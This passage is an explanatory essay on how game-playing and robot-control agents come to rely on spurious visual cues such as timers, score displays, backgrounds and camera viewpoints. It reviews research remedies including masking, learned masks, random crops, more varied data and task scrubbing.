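VPT (Video PreTraining) is a much larger agent that plays Minecraft, a 3D building game, from a first-person view. It has 250 million parameters and learned first from 70,000 hours of video of people playing, then through reinforcement learning. It usually starts by chopping down a tree, and in about 80% of episodes it makes an iron pickaxe, which takes a long series of steps.

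Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, suspected that VPT recognised trees by superficial features. To test this, they placed a villager in brown clothes under some leaves and logs, with invisible barriers to keep the villager still. In roughly 30% of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches. The researchers conclude that VPT mistook the brown figure under the green leaves for a tree trunk.

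That reading is plausible, and it would mean that VPT fails the third condition for trees. But the villager stood where the trunk should have been, with real logs above, so VPT may sometimes have been trying to reach the wood. Placing the same villager under leaves alone, and then under logs alone, would help separate these explanations. The barriers also mattered, because villagers who were free to move ran away when attacked, and VPT stopped pursuing them.

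VPT may still have a useful picture of its surroundings despite this failure. Minecraft shows the player's tools in a bar at the bottom of the screen, and a player can use them to work out which stage of the task comes next. Jucys and colleagues found VPT quite robust to having the items in different slots, so it doesn't seem to rely on a fixed pattern of pixels there. It also needs more than the current frame, since it struggled to chop a single log and couldn't craft anything when its memory was reset at every step.

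The researchers tried to prevent the attacks by blocking any punch unless VPT gave it a probability of at least 99%. In a preliminary trial, VPT left the villager alone, chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but then got stuck trying to dig through grass. All these results come from a single trained network. The researchers expect that retraining it from different random starting weights could change how it treats the villager.

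## What makes an agent depend less on the edge of its view?

Hiding a timer or score display throughout training keeps the agent from depending on it. In Sonic, this raised the reward on new levels by about 10%. When the display stays in one place, covering it with a black rectangle takes almost no effort, but someone has to decide in advance which pixels don't matter, which is easier for a score than for a radar or an opponent.

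### Hiding what a demonstrator could see

*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested agents on twelve Atari games with parts of the screen hidden. In its method, Causal-DQN, an agent that sees only the masked screen learns from the play of a trained demonstrator that sees the whole screen. The researchers used the demonstrator's saliency maps to choose regions to hide that they thought a good player could do without. These included the score in eleven games, the radar in Chopper Command, and the underground tunnel in Gopher, where a farmer protects carrots from a digging gopher.

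An agent can be misled by learning from a demonstrator who sees more than it does. In Pong, the demonstrator tends to shoot towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so these shots usually score. A learner that can't see the opponent would learn that centre shots are good in general. The opponent's position is a confounder, a hidden cause that affects both the demonstrator's choice of shot and whether the shot scores.

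Causal-DQN deals with this by assuming the worst about actions the demonstrator didn't take. Leaving out future rewards, it values an action x at

P(x) · r(x) + (1 − P(x)) · a,

where P(x) is how often the demonstrator chose x in that situation, r(x) is the average reward that followed, and a is the lowest possible reward. The full version adds the discounted value of the next situation to each part, using the worst possible next situation in the second.

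Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1. The demonstrator shoots to the centre 20% of the time, always earning 1, and to a corner 80% of the time, earning 0.5 on average. Ordinary DQN would choose the centre. The cautious values are 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 = −0.6 for the centre and 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2 for the corner, so Causal-DQN chooses the corner.

The table shows average scores after a million training steps, over five runs for each learner.

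| Agent | Gopher | Chopper Command |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator, full screen | 5,481 | 1,280 |
| Causal-DQN, masked screen | 7,327 | 1,658 |
| DQN learning from the demonstrator, masked screen | 752 | 1,076 |
| DQN learning from its own play, masked screen | 289 | 1,192 |
| Random play | 258 | 811 |

In Gopher, the demonstrator followed the gopher's movements underground. Causal-DQN couldn't see those movements, so it waited near the centre and moved when the gopher started to break through. This worked better than the demonstrator's strategy.

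The Chopper Command result is less impressive than it looks because this demonstrator played little better than random. With a stronger demonstrator that scored 21,682, Causal-DQN scored 5,410, and its gain over random play was 22% of the demonstrator's. The missing radar could explain the gap, but so could the learner's smaller network or short training. The study didn't train Causal-DQN with the full screen, so it shows that an agent can learn something without these cues, but not how much the cues would have helped.

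It is also unclear how much of the success comes from handling the confounder. The cautious formula favours whatever the demonstrator does often, so a learner that only imitated the demonstrator might have done well too, but the study didn't include one. Ordinary DQN could also make progress in the masked games, where its scores usually began to rise after about 3 million steps of its own play.

The method fails when the demonstrator's good play happens in the hidden area. In Boxing, the learner saw only the left half of the ring, but the stronger demonstrator fought on the right, and the learner scored −17. When the researchers hid the left half instead, the learner reached the maximum score of 100.

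### Keeping only the objects

Researchers can also specify what to keep instead of what to hide. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) introduced OCCAM, which finds the objects in each frame and blacks out everything else. One version keeps the objects' appearance, and another replaces each object with a plain white box. For comparison, the team also trained some agents on the ordinary picture and others on only a list of object properties such as coordinates.

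All the agents trained with PPO on the original games for 40 million frames and then played modified versions. Each score in the table combines the results of three agents that played ten games each.

| Game and change | Ordinary picture | Objects only | White boxes | List of properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 21 → −4.4 | 21 → 20 | 21 → 11.3 | 21 → −21 |
| Boxing, players recoloured | 96 → −2.4 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 | 100 → 100 |
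| Freeway, all cars stopped | 32 → 7.3 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 30 → 0 |

The Boxing results are easy to explain. White boxes have no colour, so recolouring the players makes almost no difference.

Pong is more surprising because the masks leave the opponent's paddle in view. The agents could still have used it to infer the ball's position, but they mostly didn't. The agents with the list of properties received the ball's exact position and still lost every point. An agent therefore doesn't necessarily use the right object when its input includes it.

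Blüml and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks favour things that are close together, such as the ball and the agent's own paddle just before a hit. But the agents with the ordinary picture also had convolutional networks, so this can't be the whole explanation. C51, a descendant of DQN, scored 18 against the motionless opponent while using the ordinary picture, so masking wasn't necessary. With only three trained agents per condition, some of these differences may be luck. The white-box result in Pong is especially uncertain, ranging from −2 to 20.

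In the Freeway test, the cars stood still at the edge of the frame and left the road clear. Most agents still failed to cross reliably, and masking the background didn't help. The agents had probably learned to time their moves to the traffic, and masking the background doesn't change that habit.

In Riverraid, a game about flying a jet along a river, the filter caused a new problem. Its masks removed the riverbanks, a useful part of the scenery, and this apparently encouraged the agents to memorise the river's course. They still scored about 8,000, as well as agents that could see the banks. But when the researchers made the river straight, the scores of agents with masks fell to between 2,705 and 2,932, while agents with the ordinary picture still scored 6,689.

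OCCAM's main drawback is that it needs a reliable way to find objects. In these experiments, a tool built for Atari games found them. Most versions took two to four hours per agent to train, but a version that puts each type of object in a separate image took six to ten hours.

### Masks that the agent learns for itself

An agent can learn its own mask during training. *MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2024) places a small network in front of the agent. The network gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1 and multiplies the pixel by it, so pixels given a number near 0 become almost black. It adds only 0.2% to the agent's parameters. It needs no labels showing which pixels matter and learns instead from the error of the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward.

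The mask works well only if irrelevant pixels vary during training. Grooten and colleagues therefore blended the frames with random photographs in equal parts. When the same moment comes up again, the background looks different but the expected reward is unchanged, so hiding the background makes the critic's estimates more consistent.

The team trained agents to control simulated robots in front of a plain background and then tested them with videos playing behind the robots. In the harder version of this test, the average scores over six tasks were:

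| Training | Without learned mask | With learned mask |
|---|---|---|
| Plain frames | 175 | 183 |
| Frames blended with photographs | 481 | 664 |

On plain frames, the mask made almost no difference. The photographs helped more than the mask did, but combining the two worked best on average. The combination also did better than photographs alone on a real robot arm that had to find a red dot on a screen. With videos playing behind the dot, the arm earned a reward of 0.74 per step near the end of an episode with the combination, compared with 0.47 with photographs alone.

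A game timer is harder to remove than a background video. The method is designed to remove distractions that don't predict anything, but the Sonic timer was a problem because it was predictive. If a timer helps to predict the reward in the training levels, hiding it increases the critic's error, so training favors a mask that keeps it. Blending in photographs makes the timer fainter but doesn't break its connection with the reward.

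In *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, Senapati and Hanna (2026) tested an even simpler mask, which has one learned weight for each input and uses the same weights in every situation. The inputs were measurements such as joint positions, not pixels. They added 40 irrelevant inputs to each of 12 robot-control tasks, half of them random noise and half calculated from the agent's own actions.

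Averaged over the tasks, the mask recovered much of the performance lost to the extra inputs. It did better than MaDi's kind of mask with one training algorithm and about as well with another. On an easier task, all but two of the mask's weights ended up close to 0 or 1. On a harder swimming task, where the agent performed poorly, the weights stayed in between and didn't clearly separate useful inputs from useless ones.

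Their analysis of a linear model shows why irrelevant inputs can slow learning even with unlimited data. Suppose the right output is mX + c, where X is a useful input that averages 0, and an irrelevant input D varies between 0 and 1. Because D averages ½, a positive weight on it raises the average output, much as the constant c does. Early in training, the model therefore gives D a positive weight that supplies part of c. More training eventually removes this weight, but learning takes longer. A score display that is always bright could have the same effect, even if its digits predicted nothing.

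A fixed mask would work better for a timer, which stays in one place, than for moving clouds. But if people already know where the timer is, they can cover it with a black rectangle, which has the same effect and requires no learning. Low mask weights also need checking, because if a mask reduces an input to 2% of its strength, the next layer can restore it by multiplying it by 50.

### Masks taken from human play

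Masks can also come from people, who presumably know which parts of a game matter. The agents that Krauss and Yairi trained on the parts of the picture that best predicted human actions averaged 1.10, where 1 is the score with the full view, but the results varied widely between games:

| Game | Score relative to the full view |
|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1.69 |
| Riverraid | 1.17 |
| Space Invaders | 1.10 |
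| Freeway | 0.99 |
| Seaquest | 0.86 |
| Enduro | 0.79 |

Without Ms. Pac-Man, the average is 0.98, so the apparent gain comes from one game. Masks that kept the areas where people tended to look averaged only 0.52, which suggests that recording players' eye movements is not a good substitute for learning what predicts their actions.

The method needs a few hours of human play for each game and several extra networks. The results don't show whether human masks make an agent depend less on the margin, because the score displays were switched off and there were no tests on modified games.

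### How random crops and shifts affect the margin

An easier approach is to move the picture slightly during training. A random shift moves the whole picture a few pixels in a random direction, while a random crop shows the agent a slightly smaller piece of the picture, cut from a random place.

Shifting the picture removes the advantage an overlay gets from always affecting the same inputs to the dense layer. If the picture moves by up to four pixels in each direction, the overlay can appear in 9 × 9 = 81 positions, and the network has to learn to recognise it in all of them, as it does with a moving enemy. But the timer remains visible and correct, so shifts make the agent rely less on the timer's position without weakening the connection between its digits and the best move.

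Random crops can go further, because they sometimes cut off the overlay. Suppose the agent sees a random 76-by-76-pixel crop of an 84-by-84-pixel frame. The crop can start at any of nine positions in each direction. A timer that fills the 4-by-4-pixel block in the top-left corner disappears completely if the crop starts at least four pixels from the left or top edge, which has a probability of 1 − (4/9)² = 65/81, or about 80%. An object in the centre always stays in view. This makes the margin an unreliable source of information and encourages the agent to learn from the rest of the scene.

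The same thing happens to useful cues, such as a radar at the bottom or an enemy entering from the side. Random crops sometimes leave these cues in view. Cutting off the margin permanently is riskier, as the low scores of BeamRider agents with a narrow field of view show.

Grooten and colleagues included both techniques in their tests with background videos. The table gives average scores from the easier version of the test.

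| Task | Neither | Random shifts | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | 602 | 714 | 561 |
| Balance a pole | 924 | 932 | 801 |
| Swing a pole up | 782 | 613 | 658 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 227 | 543 | 479 |
| Stand | 507 | 954 | 961 |
| Walk | 334 | 821 | 726 |
| Average | 563 | 763 | 698 |

Both techniques helped on average, but crops lowered the score in three of the six tasks. These tests changed the background rather than an overlay at the edge, such as a timer, so they show little about how much crops would reduce an agent's reliance on one.

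### More data and larger models

These remedies all require someone to choose a filter or a way of altering the picture. Training on more varied data could make that choice unnecessary, as it seems to have done for the CoinRun agents that developed readable features after training on many levels.

Yue and colleagues studied whether scale makes imitators rely less on things that merely accompany a player's move, such as the previous move. In a simple test environment, more data and deeper networks made policies rely more on the actual causes of the right action. The researchers found the same trend in video games with longer training and larger models, up to 1.2 billion parameters. This is encouraging, but it concerns causal dependence in general rather than the edge of the screen.

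Tests of large robot policies suggest that scale alone is not enough. These policies take camera images and a written instruction, and output the robot's movements. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recordings. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead. The training data included both tasks, but in different sub-collections with different surroundings. The policies apparently relied on the surroundings instead of the instruction.

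Xing and colleagues trace this to fragmentation. A large collection often consists of many smaller ones, each recorded in one place with a few camera angles and tasks. They measure how closely viewpoint and task go together on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other). For two equally large collections with no viewpoints or tasks in common, the value is

4 / (C + 4),

where C measures the variety within the collections. It is the sum of four entropies, one for the viewpoints and one for the tasks in each collection. One option has an entropy of 0 bits, two equally common options have 1 bit, and four have 2 bits.

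If each collection has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the result is 1, so the viewpoint perfectly predicts the task. If each has four viewpoints and four tasks, mixed evenly, C is 8 and the result is 1/3. Recording the original combinations a thousand more times wouldn't change either value.

The team tested this on a real robot arm with two cameras. They fine-tuned a large policy called π₀ on two tasks, each recorded from only one viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. They also tried two remedies: adding recordings of a third object from both viewpoints, and using an image generator to show each original task from the other viewpoint. The shortcut score is a human rating of how strongly the policy followed the viewpoint instead of the instruction.

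| Training data | Shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object, seen from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
| With generated views | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object helped even though the researchers never recorded the original tasks from the other viewpoint. Generated views were less effective but didn't require new recordings.

More variety can also make matters worse if the irrelevant feature does not vary independently of the task. In a simulation, the team increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. One policy's success rate under swapped viewpoints fell to zero.

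The same principle could apply to training game agents. In Sonic, researchers could start the displayed clock at a random time in every episode, so that the same pit appears with many different clock readings. Adding more levels, each with its own fixed schedule, would give the agent more to memorise, but time and place would still be linked within each level. Recordings of human players may also fall into separate groups if each streamer has a different overlay and plays different games.

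In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) tested whether some models are more prone to such shortcuts. They trained several robot policies on the same two simulated tasks, each with its own viewpoint, and then paired each instruction with the wrong viewpoint. SmolVLA, a small model, took no shortcuts, while the much larger π₀ did. Replacing the part of SmolVLA that processes images and language generally made it worse, even when the replacement scored higher on standard tests. Neither size nor general ability predicted which policies would follow the viewpoint instead of the instruction.

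This doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, who varied the size of one kind of model, whereas Gerigk and colleagues compared different designs with different earlier training. A larger model may rely on fewer shortcuts than a smaller one of the same kind, but on more than a smaller model of another kind.

Gerigk and colleagues also found a way to estimate the problem without running the robot. They compare the network's internal activity in a mismatched case with two reference points from training, one for the instructed task and one for the task that normally goes with the viewpoint. The measure is

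(distance to the instructed task − distance to the viewpoint's task) / distance between the two.

If the distances are 3 and 1 and the reference points are 4 apart, the result is 0.5, and the positive sign means the activity is closer to the viewpoint's task. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint, ranking the policies by this measure gave a similar order to ranking them by their actual shortcut rates (a rank correlation of 0.83). A similar test for a game agent could pair the timer reading from one pit with the picture of another.

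The researchers blocked different inputs at different layers and found that the viewpoint influences the planned action in early layers. In SmolVLA, later layers used the instruction to correct this, but in policies prone to shortcuts the correction was weak or went in the wrong direction. Their remedy, task scrubbing, trains a small classifier to identify the task from the visual features and trains the visual part of the network to make this harder. This encourages the policy to use the instruction. The method improved performance in mismatched conditions and often eliminated the shortcut.

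Most game agents have no written instruction to rely on. Researchers could still train the visual features so that the time is hard to read from them, but the agent would then make worse decisions when the time matters, such as whether to go for a distant bonus.

None of these robot cues is specifically at the edge of the view, and a new camera angle changes the whole image. The experiments show that large policies trained on a lot of data can still rely on irrelevant visual features, but they don't show that these policies favour the edge.

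### High scores in unfamiliar games

General-purpose models can now do well in games they have not practised, but this does not necessarily make old shortcuts irrelevant. ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability with a set of interactive games. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The leading models scored under 1% when the test came out in March.

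In *CausalGame*, published in July 2026, agents survived without identifying the hidden mechanism, which is a reason for caution about such scores. Neither result shows which pixels a model uses. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that the model chose successful actions, and the model is unlikely to have memorised a schedule for an unfamiliar game. But if a game showed the same information in two places, the model could succeed by reading either. A model that fails to explain a mechanism in *CausalGame* may have located every object correctly and drawn the wrong conclusion about the rules.

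The gap between Astra's two scores also shows that performance depends on the setup around the model. Researchers would have to run masking experiments with the setup held fixed to learn whether Astra relies on the edge of its view.
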